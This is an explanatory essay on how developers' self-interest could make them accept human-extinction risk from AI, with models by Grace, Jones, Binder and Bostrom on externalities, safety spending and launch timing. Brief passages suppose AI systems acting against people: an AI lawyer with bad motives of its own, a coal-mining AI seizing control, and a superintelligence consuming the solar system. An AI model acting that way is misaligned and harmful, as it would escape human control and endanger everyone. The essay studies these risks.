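# Developer Self-Interest and Human Extinction: Selfish and Considerate Developers of Advanced Technology

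## The question and the terms it needs

Some technologies could kill everyone if they went wrong. The people who build such a technology usually have the most say in whether it is released, and they receive a good part of the gain if it works. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether this arrangement could itself lead to human extinction, and how much the answer depends on what the builders care about. Most of their work is about artificial intelligence, but the reasoning applies to any technology that could cause extinction.

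*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace for the research group AI Impacts, describes a company that has the largest AI model to date ready for release. The person in charge must either release it or try to call the project off. They believe that at some scale a model becomes a threat to humanity's existence, but they are very unsure at what scale, and they put the chance that this model is the dangerous one at 1%. Calling the project off would badly damage their career.

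Grace's decision-maker values the future of humanity a lot, but not ten times as much as their career. Even if they did value it ten times as much, a 1% chance of losing it would be only as bad for them as losing a tenth of their career, so they would release the technology if they stood to lose more than that by cancelling it. For the rest of the world, with just over eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone equals about 80 million expected deaths, not counting people who haven't been born yet.

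### The basic terms

A *developer* is a person, company or state that builds a technology and has a say in its release. *Extinction risk* is the probability that a given act or technology ends the human species. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) uses a wider category, existential risk, which also includes disasters that humanity survives but that permanently and drastically limit what it could become.

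Two terms come from economics. An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an act that falls on people other than the one who acts, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. Extinction is an odd externality because the developer dies too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds its model of rival AI developers on this difference. Every player bears the loss equally, whereas in the textbook case a third party bears all of it. A *public good* is something people enjoy whether or not they pay for it, such as street lighting. Bostrom classed lower existential risk as a global public good, which markets may undersupply. If a company spends an extra year on safety, nearly all the benefit goes to strangers who owe it nothing.

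Artificial general intelligence, or *AGI*, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. *Superintelligence*, by a standard definition used in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), is AI "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, think it conceivable that AI could cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence.

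*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend. The economist Mattias Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, describes the problem as ensuring that systems much more powerful than people still act in line with human values and intentions. Developers and humanity can intend different things, so a system could do exactly what its owner wants and still be bad for everyone else.

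A *selfish* developer counts only gains and losses to themselves and perhaps to those close to them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* extends the term to actors who care more about the survival of their own ideals or descendants than about humanity's. A *considerate* developer gives real weight to the interests of the people affected and accepts some personal loss to act on them. Much of the difference is in the *weight on others*, which is how much a developer counts a stranger's loss against an equal loss of their own, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally). Nearly everyone falls somewhere in between, including the person with the 1% model. Being considerate in this sense is a weaker requirement than having the "altruistic" values of *Possible divergence in AGI risk tolerance*, which include the interests of all future generations as well as the present one.

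A selfish developer need not be malicious. Critch and Krueger distinguish three reasons someone might knowingly release an AI system that humanity cannot survive: indifference, malice and confusion. Their indifferent developer pursues some other goal, with extinction as an inevitable side effect. Their malicious developer is a military or terrorist organisation that hopes to control the system and threaten its enemies with it, so it does not aim at extinction either. Their confused developer is decent but has been persuaded by bad moral arguments to release the system. The selfish developer in the 1% case is milder than the indifferent one. They would stop if extinction were certain, since they would die too, but they accept some risk of it.

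Carelessness also differs from selfishness, because it means failing to check the risk. A developer who loves humanity may still carelessly skip the tests, and a selfish developer may run every test, correctly estimate the risk at 1%, and release anyway.

### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that developers' self-interest endangers the species goes like this:

1. The technology could kill everyone.
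2. Its developers decide whether to release it.
3. They gain privately if it works.
4. Most of the loss, if it kills everyone, falls on other people.
5. Nothing else stops them.

Therefore developers accept more risk than is good for humanity.

The argument predicts a gap between the risk of extinction that actual developers accept and the risk that a developer who cared about everyone equally would accept. It leaves open whether extinction is likely, and its benchmark is not zero risk. Bostrom counted a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster in its own right, and in 2002 he favoured getting superintelligence early because it could help against other dangers. A developer who cared about everyone equally might therefore release a system with some chance of killing everyone, if waiting looked worse.

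The list also leaves out a step, which is that private gain and widely spread loss distort a decision only if the developer counts their own stake for more than other people's. Someone whose weight on others was 1 could agree with all five premises and still choose as humanity would want, provided they judged the risk correctly and had no rivals to worry about. The developer need not be totally selfish, though. Anyone with a weight below 1 leans towards release, which is why Grace put the argument in terms of people with normal values.

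Each premise has doubters, and the first has the most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Alexander Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The columnist Parmy Olson reports in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade. Olson also reports that Amjad Masad, chief executive of the software company Replit, expects bottlenecks that will take years to clear, and that the computer scientist Andrew Ng once likened the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody can settle this by counting past cases. But the argument requires only that the probability be above zero and that the private gain be large enough to outweigh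 the developer's own share of the risk.

Developers do not always control the release of their systems. Critch and Krueger allow for theft, accidental leaks, and systems that become dangerous only when combined with another group's work, a kind of "AI pollution" for which no single team is responsible.

There is some survey evidence on who bears the loss. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasons and revise. Their 272 experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and gave developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, the most responsibility for dealing with those risks. The researchers call this a form of moral hazard. The finding applies only partly to extinction. The study covered 24 kinds of risk over five years, and its top severity level began at a million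 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. A developer could come through many such disasters unharmed, but not an extinction. Most of the loss from extinction would still fall on others, because there are eight billion of them.

The claim that nothing else stops developers is too strong if taken literally. Saeri and colleagues note that regulations already target the leading AI developers, although much of the governance so far has been voluntary self-governance. The premise needs only that outside pressure is too weak to close the gap. David Forrest's *Regulating Nanotechnology Development* (1989) gives one reason to expect this in its discussion of strict liability, the rule that whoever causes harm must pay for it even without fault. No developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, Forrest wrote, and if civilisation is gone "there won't be anyone around to collect damages".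 Elsewhere in the paper, Forrest suggested that liability for the whole biosphere would be large enough to make developers careful. The point about collection seems stronger, since developers have little reason to fear damages that no one could collect.

The premises fit biology about as well as they fit AI. Bostrom described a group of Australian researchers who were trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus did not affect humans, but some suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. Although the researchers made the virus by accident, they chose to publish the work in the open literature soon afterward. In decisions of that kind, a laboratory gets the credit while the whole world shares the hazard. Bostrom also complained that safety reviews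 of potentially hazardous physics experiments often relied on the integrity of researchers with a personal stake in going ahead.

### Other explanations of the danger

A technology could kill everyone for reasons that have little to do with selfishness. The main other explanation is competition. In a *race*, being first brings a large prize and caution slows developers down, so even a developer who would like to be careful may feel unable to. Grace adds that if others will release a dangerous system anyway, one more release adds little to the total risk, which gives people who would have held back if the decision were theirs alone a reason to go ahead.

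Polborn's model sharpens the conflict between the two explanations. Each player chooses how far to restrain a risky technology, and looser restraint makes it both more dangerous and more useful for beating the others. The players care only about their own payoffs. Two or more players can end up being extremely reckless even when they all value winning far less than they fear catastrophe. A lone player, however selfish, has no reason in this model to take any risk, because it wins the prize whatever it does. That result assumes that a more powerful technology is useful only against a rival. In Grace's example, the developer gains money and career benefits from the release itself, so a selfish developer with no competitor still has a reason to take risks. How much of the risk can be blamed on motive depends a good deal on which case is closer to a real AI company.

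Developers can also make honest mistakes. Polborn recalls that the first test of a hydrogen bomb using dry fuel gave two and a half times the yield its designers had calculated, because they had assumed that one isotope in the fuel, lithium-7, was relatively inert. They had every reason to want the right answer. Critch and Krueger have separate categories for developers who fail to see that their system has become too powerful to stop and for those who see its power but wrongly believe it is aligned. Better values would correct either mistake only by making people check harder.

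Disasters caused by ill will need less explanation. Bostrom worried about a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" with an engineered virus, and such a person is not weighing private profit against a small chance of disaster.

The last rival explanation is that alignment may be too hard. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The outcome is the same whether that person was generous or greedy. If alignment is this hard, developers' motives matter earlier, when they decide whether to build a superintelligence and how long to wait.

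These explanations can all be partly true, but they call for different remedies. Making developers bear the consequences of the risks they create would help with selfishness, but it wouldn't prevent a miscalculation about how an isotope behaves. An agreement between rivals would end a race, but it wouldn't stop a single developer from taking the gamble alone.

### From the atom bomb to the present debate

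Physicists were the first developers to face a decision like the one about the 1% model. In 1942, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote in his memoirs that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than running any chance of ending mankind. In the account that Polborn quotes, Compton later settled on a maximum risk of about three in a million, the calculated risk came out slightly below it, and the project went on. Polborn calls the precision of that limit "pure fantasy", since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. The explosion could not have ignited the air, but nobody knew that for sure at the time.

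In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in *Wired*, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, pointed to a change in who was developing dangerous technologies. Governments had built the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century, largely in their own laboratories. Companies were building the new technologies of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, driven "by great financial rewards and global competition", and Joy observed that there was no profit in publicising the dangers. He did not try to separate the effects of private gain from those of competition. He also described a non-financial reward, quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson on the "glitter" of nuclear weapons for those who work on them. Companies developing such new technologies have appeared, as Joy forecast, but the molecular assemblers that he thought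 quite likely within twenty years have not.

Two years later Bostrom made the economic argument that risk reduction is a public good, and added that humanity cannot learn about extinction by trial and error. The discussion then narrowed towards AI. Critch and Krueger classified the ways developers might release a system that humanity could not survive, and Grace stated the argument from private gain in a form close to the five premises. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Some researchers objected, including Guillaume Lajoie and Sridhar in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*.

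By September 2026, the companies' own staff were among those objecting. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the company and its competitors were "gambling with our lives". In Tom Chivers's summary in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), the industry had not internalised the stakes. Days earlier, leaders of OpenAI had described AI as speeding into a scary and uncontrollable phase, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

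Most of the people who say such things keep building. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* lists their reasons: the benefits are worth the risk, nobody can make dangerous AI safe without building it first, and someone less responsible will get there if they slow down. A considerate developer could sincerely hold all of these beliefs, but a selfish developer would also find them convenient, so the two can look much the same from outside.

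## Why extinction risk costs a developer less than it costs everyone

Anyone who releases a technology that kills everyone dies too, but Katja Grace argues on the AI Impacts page that someone who strongly dislikes the idea of human extinction can still want to do something that makes it more likely. They must stand to gain materially from the act, and it must carry only a risk of extinction or a danger that lies far in the future, because a certain and immediate disaster would wipe out the gain. They must also not value humanity's survival radically more than their other interests.

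In one of her examples, a customer needs legal work and can pay a human lawyer $10,000 or use an AI system for $100. The customer believes that the AI lawyer has bad motives of its own, and that humanity is gradually losing power as resources pass to systems like it. They care about this, but their own case adds very little to the problem, and they aren't willing to pay another $9,900 to avoid adding it. Customers are therefore less likely to punish a developer for extinction risk than a carmaker for faulty brakes. The buyer of a car is in it when the brakes fail, but with extinction risk the buyer's share of the harm is as small as the seller's.

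Her other example is the 1% model, where the choice depends on how many careers humanity's future is worth to the person in charge. If it is worth ten, and they would lose half their career by cancelling, they will release a model with any risk below 5%. If they would lose their whole career, they will release a model with any risk below 10%. They would give up a whole career over a 1% risk only if they valued humanity's future at more than a hundred careers.

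Grace thinks such situations will be common if advanced AI is dangerous. In many scenarios, the disaster takes decades to arrive. People value future benefits to strangers much less than immediate benefits to themselves, and many say they don't care about humanity's survival for its own sake. An AI system can also serve its owner's short-term goals but harm everyone later. For example, a system that mines coal very well for a coal company could eventually gain enough control to mine it destructively.

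The point about decades looks weaker now than it did in 2022. Someone who expects a real chance of extinction within ten years, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic does, expects to be alive for it. Grace also concludes only that many people would have a reason to deploy dangerous systems. The philosopher Leonard Dung goes further in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He takes it as a premise that incentives and coordination problems will lead people to build AI capable of disempowering humanity if they can. Grace's examples don't establish that by themselves, although one willing developer might be enough for it to happen.

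### The loss in dollars

Economists price small risks of death by what people would pay to remove them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use figures of around $10 million or more for an average American (Charles Jones, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, 2025). At $10 million per life, a 1% risk of extinction costs a developer $100,000 in expectation. It costs eight billion people $800 trillion, about seven times what the whole world produces in a year.

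That total applies an American value of life to everyone, but most people could never pay that much for their own safety. A value of $1 million per life may be closer to what people worldwide could afford. The lower figure reflects their incomes and doesn't mean that poorer people's lives matter less. At that value, the same 1% risk costs $80 trillion. An American developer would still value their own life at $10 million, so everyone's loss is about 800 million times the developer's, down from eight billion times in the first calculation.

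| Chance of extinction | Developer's own expected loss | Everyone's, at $10 million a life | Everyone's, at $1 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $8 trillion | $800 billion |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $80 trillion | $8 trillion |
| 1% | $100,000 | $800 trillion | $80 trillion |
| 10% | $1 million | $8,000 trillion | $800 trillion |

These sums leave out future generations. The developer's column is also least reliable at the highest risks, because nobody would accept certain death for $10 million. At those risks, fear of dying may well restrain a developer more than the table implies.

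The same arithmetic applies to the AI lawyer. Suppose each client who chooses it adds one in ten billion to the chance of extinction. That costs the client a tenth of a cent and saves them $9,900. At the lower value of life, it costs humanity $800,000. If a hundred million people choose it, they save almost a trillion dollars in total and raise the risk by about one percentage point, which is an $80 trillion loss. Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes polluters who likewise weigh only their own share of the damage from their waste.

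A selfish developer ignores a technology's benefits to other people as well as their losses, but still takes too much risk whenever the developer's share of the gain is larger than their share of the loss. Suppose a release is worth $1 million to the developer and $1 trillion to the world. The developer breaks even at a 10% risk of extinction. Humanity as a whole, valuing each life at $1 million, breaks even at a risk of about one in 8,000, so the developer accepts a risk 800 times too high. The developer's share of the loss here is around one in 800 million, and almost any personal reward will be a larger share of the gain than that.

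*AGI deployment as an act of aggression* answers the point about shared gains differently. It argues that even a successful AGI would probably benefit the company that built it far more than the public, and that doing someone a favour by force is wrong in any case. Its example is a stranger who grabs a short-sighted person in an alley, drugs them, and gives them laser eye surgery. This objection is about consent, which the dollar sums don't measure.

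A developer would also need very little concern for others to reject the risk, if that concern added up from one person to the next. A developer who values each stranger's life at a millionth of their own would value eight billion strangers as much as 8,000 of their own lives. At $10 million a life, a 1% risk of extinction would then feel like an $800 million loss, which few people would accept for the sake of a career. Grace's decision-maker instead cares about humanity as one large thing, which they weigh against their career.

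So much depends on whether real people's concern grows with the number of strangers at risk. Grace points out that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more, but this is consistent with either answer. Someone who won't give up a dollar to do a stranger a hundred dollars' worth of good values the stranger's benefit at less than a hundredth of their own. They might value it at a millionth, which would be enough to stop them from taking the extinction risk, or at zero.

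### Launching too early

The gap between private and social loss also affects when a developer launches. Suppose the benefit of launching an AGI grows every year while the risk falls, because the technology improves and researchers get better at controlling it. At first the expected loss is larger than the gain, and even a selfish developer waits. Eventually the gain exceeds the loss, but the date depends on whether the developer counts only its own loss or everyone's.

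Suppose a company has 1,000 people who care only about money and their own lives, which they value at $10 million each, or $10 billion in total. Launching their technology today would gain them $1 billion, and each year of waiting adds $0.5 billion to that gain. The risk of extinction is 20% today and halves every two years. Launching now means an expected loss of $2 billion, so they wait. A year later, the risk is about 14%, and the gain of $1.5 billion exceeds the expected loss of $1.4 billion, so launching is worthwhile for them. If all eight billion people's lives are valued at $1 million each, and the world gains a thousand times as much as the company, humanity breaks even after about fifteen years, when the risk is roughly 0.1%.

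The figures are illustrative, and different ones would give a different gap. The argument also has a flaw as it stands, because launching becomes better than never launching at the break-even point, but waiting may be better still. A patient company with no rivals would not launch after one year, because in this example the gain is still growing and the risk is still falling. It would wait until it would lose more from another year's delay than it would gain from the further fall in risk.

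The company still launches too early under that rule. Between the end of the first year and the end of the second, the risk drops by about four percentage points, which is worth some $400 million to the company's staff and more than $300 trillion to humanity. If a year's delay costs the company a net $1 billion, it launches, even though people elsewhere would gladly have paid it to wait.

A lone selfish person is unlikely to build an AGI, but a large organisation could also accept a risk of extinction for enough profit, even if it counted the lives of all its staff and their families. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff with four close relatives each. Those 25,000 lives are worth $250 billion at the American figure, so a 1% risk costs them $2.5 billion. This would rule out many products. But if they expected to make $10 billion from the release, they would accept any risk below 4%, even though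 the staff and their relatives are only about three in every million of the people who would die.

A bigger company has little more reason to avoid extinction risk, since the extra staff add to the lives at stake but also want a share of the gain. Even in a company of a million employees, only a few have a say in the launch, and they may be thinking of their own families and their own share of the gain. Governments have far more lives to protect than any company, yet during the Cold War they still risked nuclear war in the hope of gaining an advantage.

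Another reply is that governments will regulate AI, as they have nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Individuals or small groups could in principle make some of these weapons, but the few who have tried have done little global damage. Turning published research into a working weapon takes expertise and organisation, and a dangerous AI system may take just as much engineering. This doesn't reassure me about large companies, which already have the engineers. And if hardware becomes cheap and the last steps turn out to depend only on algorithms, small groups could launch a system that larger, more careful organisations had held back.

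### What selfish people would pay for safety

It would be easy to conclude that selfish people don't care about preventing extinction. Jones reached nearly the opposite result. The model in the 2025 paper takes it for granted that someone will develop AI, and then calculates how much people should spend on making it safer. It has one typical person with an income *y*, who divides it between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. More spending lowers the probability of extinction, δ(*x*). If humanity survives, the person enjoys the rest of their life, which has a value *V*. They choose *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

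u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*

Here u(*c*) is the satisfaction they get from consumption now, and β discounts the rest of their life because it lies in the future. Extinction can happen only at the end of the first period, which lasts ten years in the main version. The sum leaves out children, strangers and future generations, so the person is strictly selfish.

They should keep adding to safety spending until one more dollar would do them as much good spent on consumption. Economists call this the first-order condition:

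u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β × *V*

The left side is the extra satisfaction from consuming another dollar. The right side is the fall in risk that another dollar of safety buys, multiplied by the discounted value of the person's remaining life. Jones rearranges the condition to find *s*, the share of income that should go to safety:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends one percent more, and Jones considers a value of at least 0.01 plausible. The risk is 1%. The value of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption, is roughly 180 ($10 million divided by about $56,000 per American). Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so selfish people could reasonably want at least that share of GDP to go to reducing the risk from AI. For comparison, the United States gave up economic activity worth nearly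 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

That estimate ignores the diminishing returns to safety spending. In the full model, Jones assumes that half of the 1% risk would remain however much people spent, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. People are willing to pay this much for a third of a percentage point because their remaining lives are worth many years of consumption to them. With a life valued at $5 million, the best share falls to 8.3%. Counting one future generation the size of the present one raises it to 29.5%.

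The 15.8% figure shouldn't carry much weight, since nobody has measured how well safety spending works. Jones ran ten million simulations, drawing the main unknowns at random from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. But in a third of the runs it was zero, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. It seems safer to conclude that selfish people would often want a lot of safety spending than to pick a particular amount.

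However, everyone in this model is identical and pays the same amount, so when one person chooses to spend more, the whole society spends more. Someone who gives money on their own buys far less safety. In the model, it is best to spend nothing if the effectiveness of spending, multiplied by what people would pay to remove the avoidable part of the risk, is below 1. In the main version, the result is about 3.

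Jones doesn't apply the test to a person acting alone, but it is simple to adjust. One payer among *N* people gets only 1/*N* of the effect, so the result becomes roughly 3/*N*. In a society of ten people it is 0.3, and nobody gives anything. For one of about 340 million Americans, it is about one hundred-millionth. The same selfish people who would vote for a safety tax of 15.8% would each contribute nothing if the choice were voluntary. This is the public-good problem that Bostrom pointed to in 2002, and it arises even if nobody is unusually greedy.

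AI developers have much more influence over extinction risk than an ordinary taxpayer, since they can make their own systems safer. But they have too little reason to pay for the safety improvements. Suppose a company could spend $100 million to reduce the risk of extinction from its system from 1% to 0.9%. If a life is valued at $10 million, the improvement is worth $10,000 to each person. That makes it worth $3.4 trillion to Americans as a whole, but only $50 million to a staff of 5,000, which is half of what it costs. If the company counts only the lives of its staff, it won't make the improvement.

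The argument that people would pay a great deal to avoid existential risks is older than the current debate about AI. Jones cites Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) and Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), which both based it on the value of life. Economists call it a market failure when people would pay trillions for protection but no seller can collect the money. Jones sees "huge externalities" in what AI labs do and thinks the outcome without intervention is almost certainly Pareto inefficient, meaning that some other arrangement would leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off. For example, the public could pay developers to take more care, and both sides would gain. But billions of people can't easily negotiate such a deal, and each would rather someone else paid.

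Governments exist partly to solve problems of this kind, but extinction risk may be harder for them to address than pollution. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues that societies can overcome ordinary tragedies of the commons when experience teaches them to act together, but that psychological habits and political forces lead people to neglect rare catastrophes. People who live near a smoky factory know how it harms them and can demand a rule against it. Voters have no such experience of extinction, so they may never ask for the safety spending that even their selfish interests would justify.

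## Whether fear of their own death restrains selfish developers

Factory owners can avoid their own smoke by living upwind, but a developer whose technology kills everyone loses their own life, their family and whatever money the technology was going to make them. Even a completely selfish developer should therefore want to be careful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill us all. In an online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they anticipate this objection by asking why anyone would build such a thing when the builders would die too.

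The objection is decisive only if death is certain. It is weaker when death is only a risk, because selfish developers are going to die anyway, most of them within a few decades, and a sufficiently advanced technology might prevent that. Fear of death gives them a reason to wait while the technology gets safer, but also a reason not to wait too long.

### When a selfish developer would launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) mentions a minimal model of this choice that Binder published in 2021. The background risk, *m*, is the yearly chance of dying from causes other than the launch while waiting. The launch risk, *r*, is the one-off chance that launching kills everyone, and it falls at a rate *k* each year as safety research improves. In the model, a successful launch permanently ends all danger, and the developer wants the best possible chance of surviving to that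 point.

The chance of surviving *t* years of waiting is e^(−*mt*), and the chance that the launch then succeeds is 1 − *r*. The developer picks the date that makes the product of the two as large as possible:

e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *r*)

Another year of waiting lowers the launch risk by about *k* × *r*. It also brings a chance *m* of dying first, which costs the developer something only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is *m* × (1 − *r*). The best moment comes when the two are equal:

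*k* × *r* = *m* × (1 − *r*), which gives *r* = *m* / (*k* + *m*)

The developer does better to wait until the launch risk falls below this level, and then to launch. The initial risk affects only how long the developer waits.

For humanity as a whole, *m* is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If *m* is 0.1% and the launch risk falls at 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk reaches about 1%. For a selfish developer, *m* is the yearly chance of their own death. If *m* is 1%, they launch when the risk reaches about 9%. From a starting risk of 20%, the selfish developer waits about eight years, but humanity would do best to wait about thirty. A government that fears a nuclear attack might reason about its own survival in the same way as the selfish developer.

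Fear of death does restrain the developer here, who accepts a risk nine times too high, compared with 800 times too high in the earlier $1 million example. The gap is smaller because this developer can gain only survival, which is also what they stand to lose. A bonus or a place in history would widen it again. Nine times too high is still a lot, since a 9% risk of extinction means more than 700 million expected deaths.

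The gap also creates a problem for people who share safety techniques. Suppose the launch risk is 15%, so the selfish developer is still waiting, and someone publishes a technique that cuts it to 8%. The developer now launches at once, although humanity would be better off if they waited for 1%. Without the technique, the same developer would have launched about five years later at a risk of 9%, so publishing raises the total risk only if something, such as a new law, would have stopped them in those five years. Some techniques also speed up later safety work. If the risk fell at 20% a year instead of 10%, the selfish developer would wait until it was below 5%.

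### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's own paper counts years of life. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year, they would have about 1,400. Launching immediately with an extinction risk *x* then raises average life expectancy, compared with never launching, if

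(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

Bostrom's 97% figure is the risk at which an immediate launch stops adding to average life expectancy, in a model where the only alternative is never launching. He does not call that risk acceptable. When he adds the option of waiting for a safer launch, his rule for when to launch is almost the same as Binder's. If people have 40 years left to live and the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19%.

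The length of the wait depends on how fast safety improves and on *discounting*, which means giving less weight to later years. The table gives Bostrom's results for some middling cases, first without discounting and then with discounting at 3% a year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now / launch now | launch now / never launch | launch now / never launch |
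| 1% | launch now / launch now | launch now / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years | 13.8 years / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |

Without discounting, the longest waits come when safety improves slowly but steadily. Waits are shorter when safety improves very fast, because the work is soon finished, and when it hardly improves at all, because people would die during the wait for almost no gain in safety.

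Discounting matters most when progress is slow. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. The highest risk a selfish developer would accept to launch now rather than never therefore drops from 97% to 44%. A selfish developer who cares mainly about the next few decades has less to gain from a very long life, and so has more reason to be careful.

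People may also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. One version of the model allows for this, keeps the 3% discount rate, and assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best choice is to wait a little over eight years and launch when the risk is about 21%.

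Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and he makes no policy recommendation.

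The model adds up the years of every living person and leaves out people who will be born only if humanity survives, which makes it *person-affecting* rather than selfish. A selfish developer would count only their own years, but would launch on the same day as one who counted everyone's. Everyone in the model has the same 40 years to lose and the same 1,400 to gain, so multiplying both by eight billion doesn't change the best launch date.

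Selfish and considerate developers would choose differently if the developer stood to gain more than other people. Bostrom notes that those who take part in a successful launch might get a disproportionate share of the profits and glory. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared that powerful people might align the AI to themselves and keep everyone else in servitude. Even in a mild case, where one person in ten (likely including the developer) gets the longer life and the rest keep their 40 years, any extinction risk at all makes nine people in ten worse off.

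### The case against counting years

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that hardly anyone thinks about the end of the world in this way. If someone were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, they would probably find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

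In the comments on the paper, Jan Kulveit made the related point that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Patients normally decide whether to have surgery, but in Kulveit's view the paper's analysis gives that decision to a social planner who counts only years of life and their quality. Bostrom replied that one can work out the trade-offs without saying who should decide. He agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but added that concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He left the wish for the world not to end to possible future work.

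Another commenter, habryka, called it "deeply sociopathic" to be indifferent to everyone who might live later. habryka argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might well have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about all possible future people. Several of his earlier papers worked out what follows from caring about future people, and he sees value in doing the same for other views. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth.

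Kulveit and Haggstrom accuse the paper of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. They have a point about the presentation. The paper disclaims any policy advice, but its abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and the table with the 97% figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". A hurried reader could easily mistake the calculation for a recommendation. Haggstrom worries most about one possible reader, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

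Most of these are objections to using the model as a guide to what society should do. They matter less for predicting what a selfish developer would do, since a sociopathic view can still accurately describe how somebody behaves. The objection about what people want does affect the prediction. Another commenter observed that many people, religious or not, distrust the pursuit of immortality and might find a life of centuries repellent. A developer who felt that way would have much less to gain from a launch, so fear of death would restrain them more. People who choose to build superintelligence may well find such a long life more attractive than most people do.

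One commenter said that the 1,400-year lifespan looked arbitrary, and that a million years would have made an immediate launch best in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. But he said the fuller models don't recommend an immediate launch in nearly every case, even for lifespans of a billion years. His claim holds at a 3% discount rate, where an endless life is worth only slightly more than one of 1,400 years, and the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching rises only from 44% to 45%.

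Others asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Ordinary medical research might slow ageing, and cryonics, which preserves people after death in the hope of reviving them later, might let some people wait. Bostrom accepted that progress in either would be a reason to launch later, though progress on ageing has been slow and very few people sign up for cryonics. In Binder's model, research on ageing could likewise make selfish developers more careful without changing their values. If medicine cut their yearly chance of death from 1% to 0.1%, they would wait until the launch risk fell to about 1%, just as humanity should.

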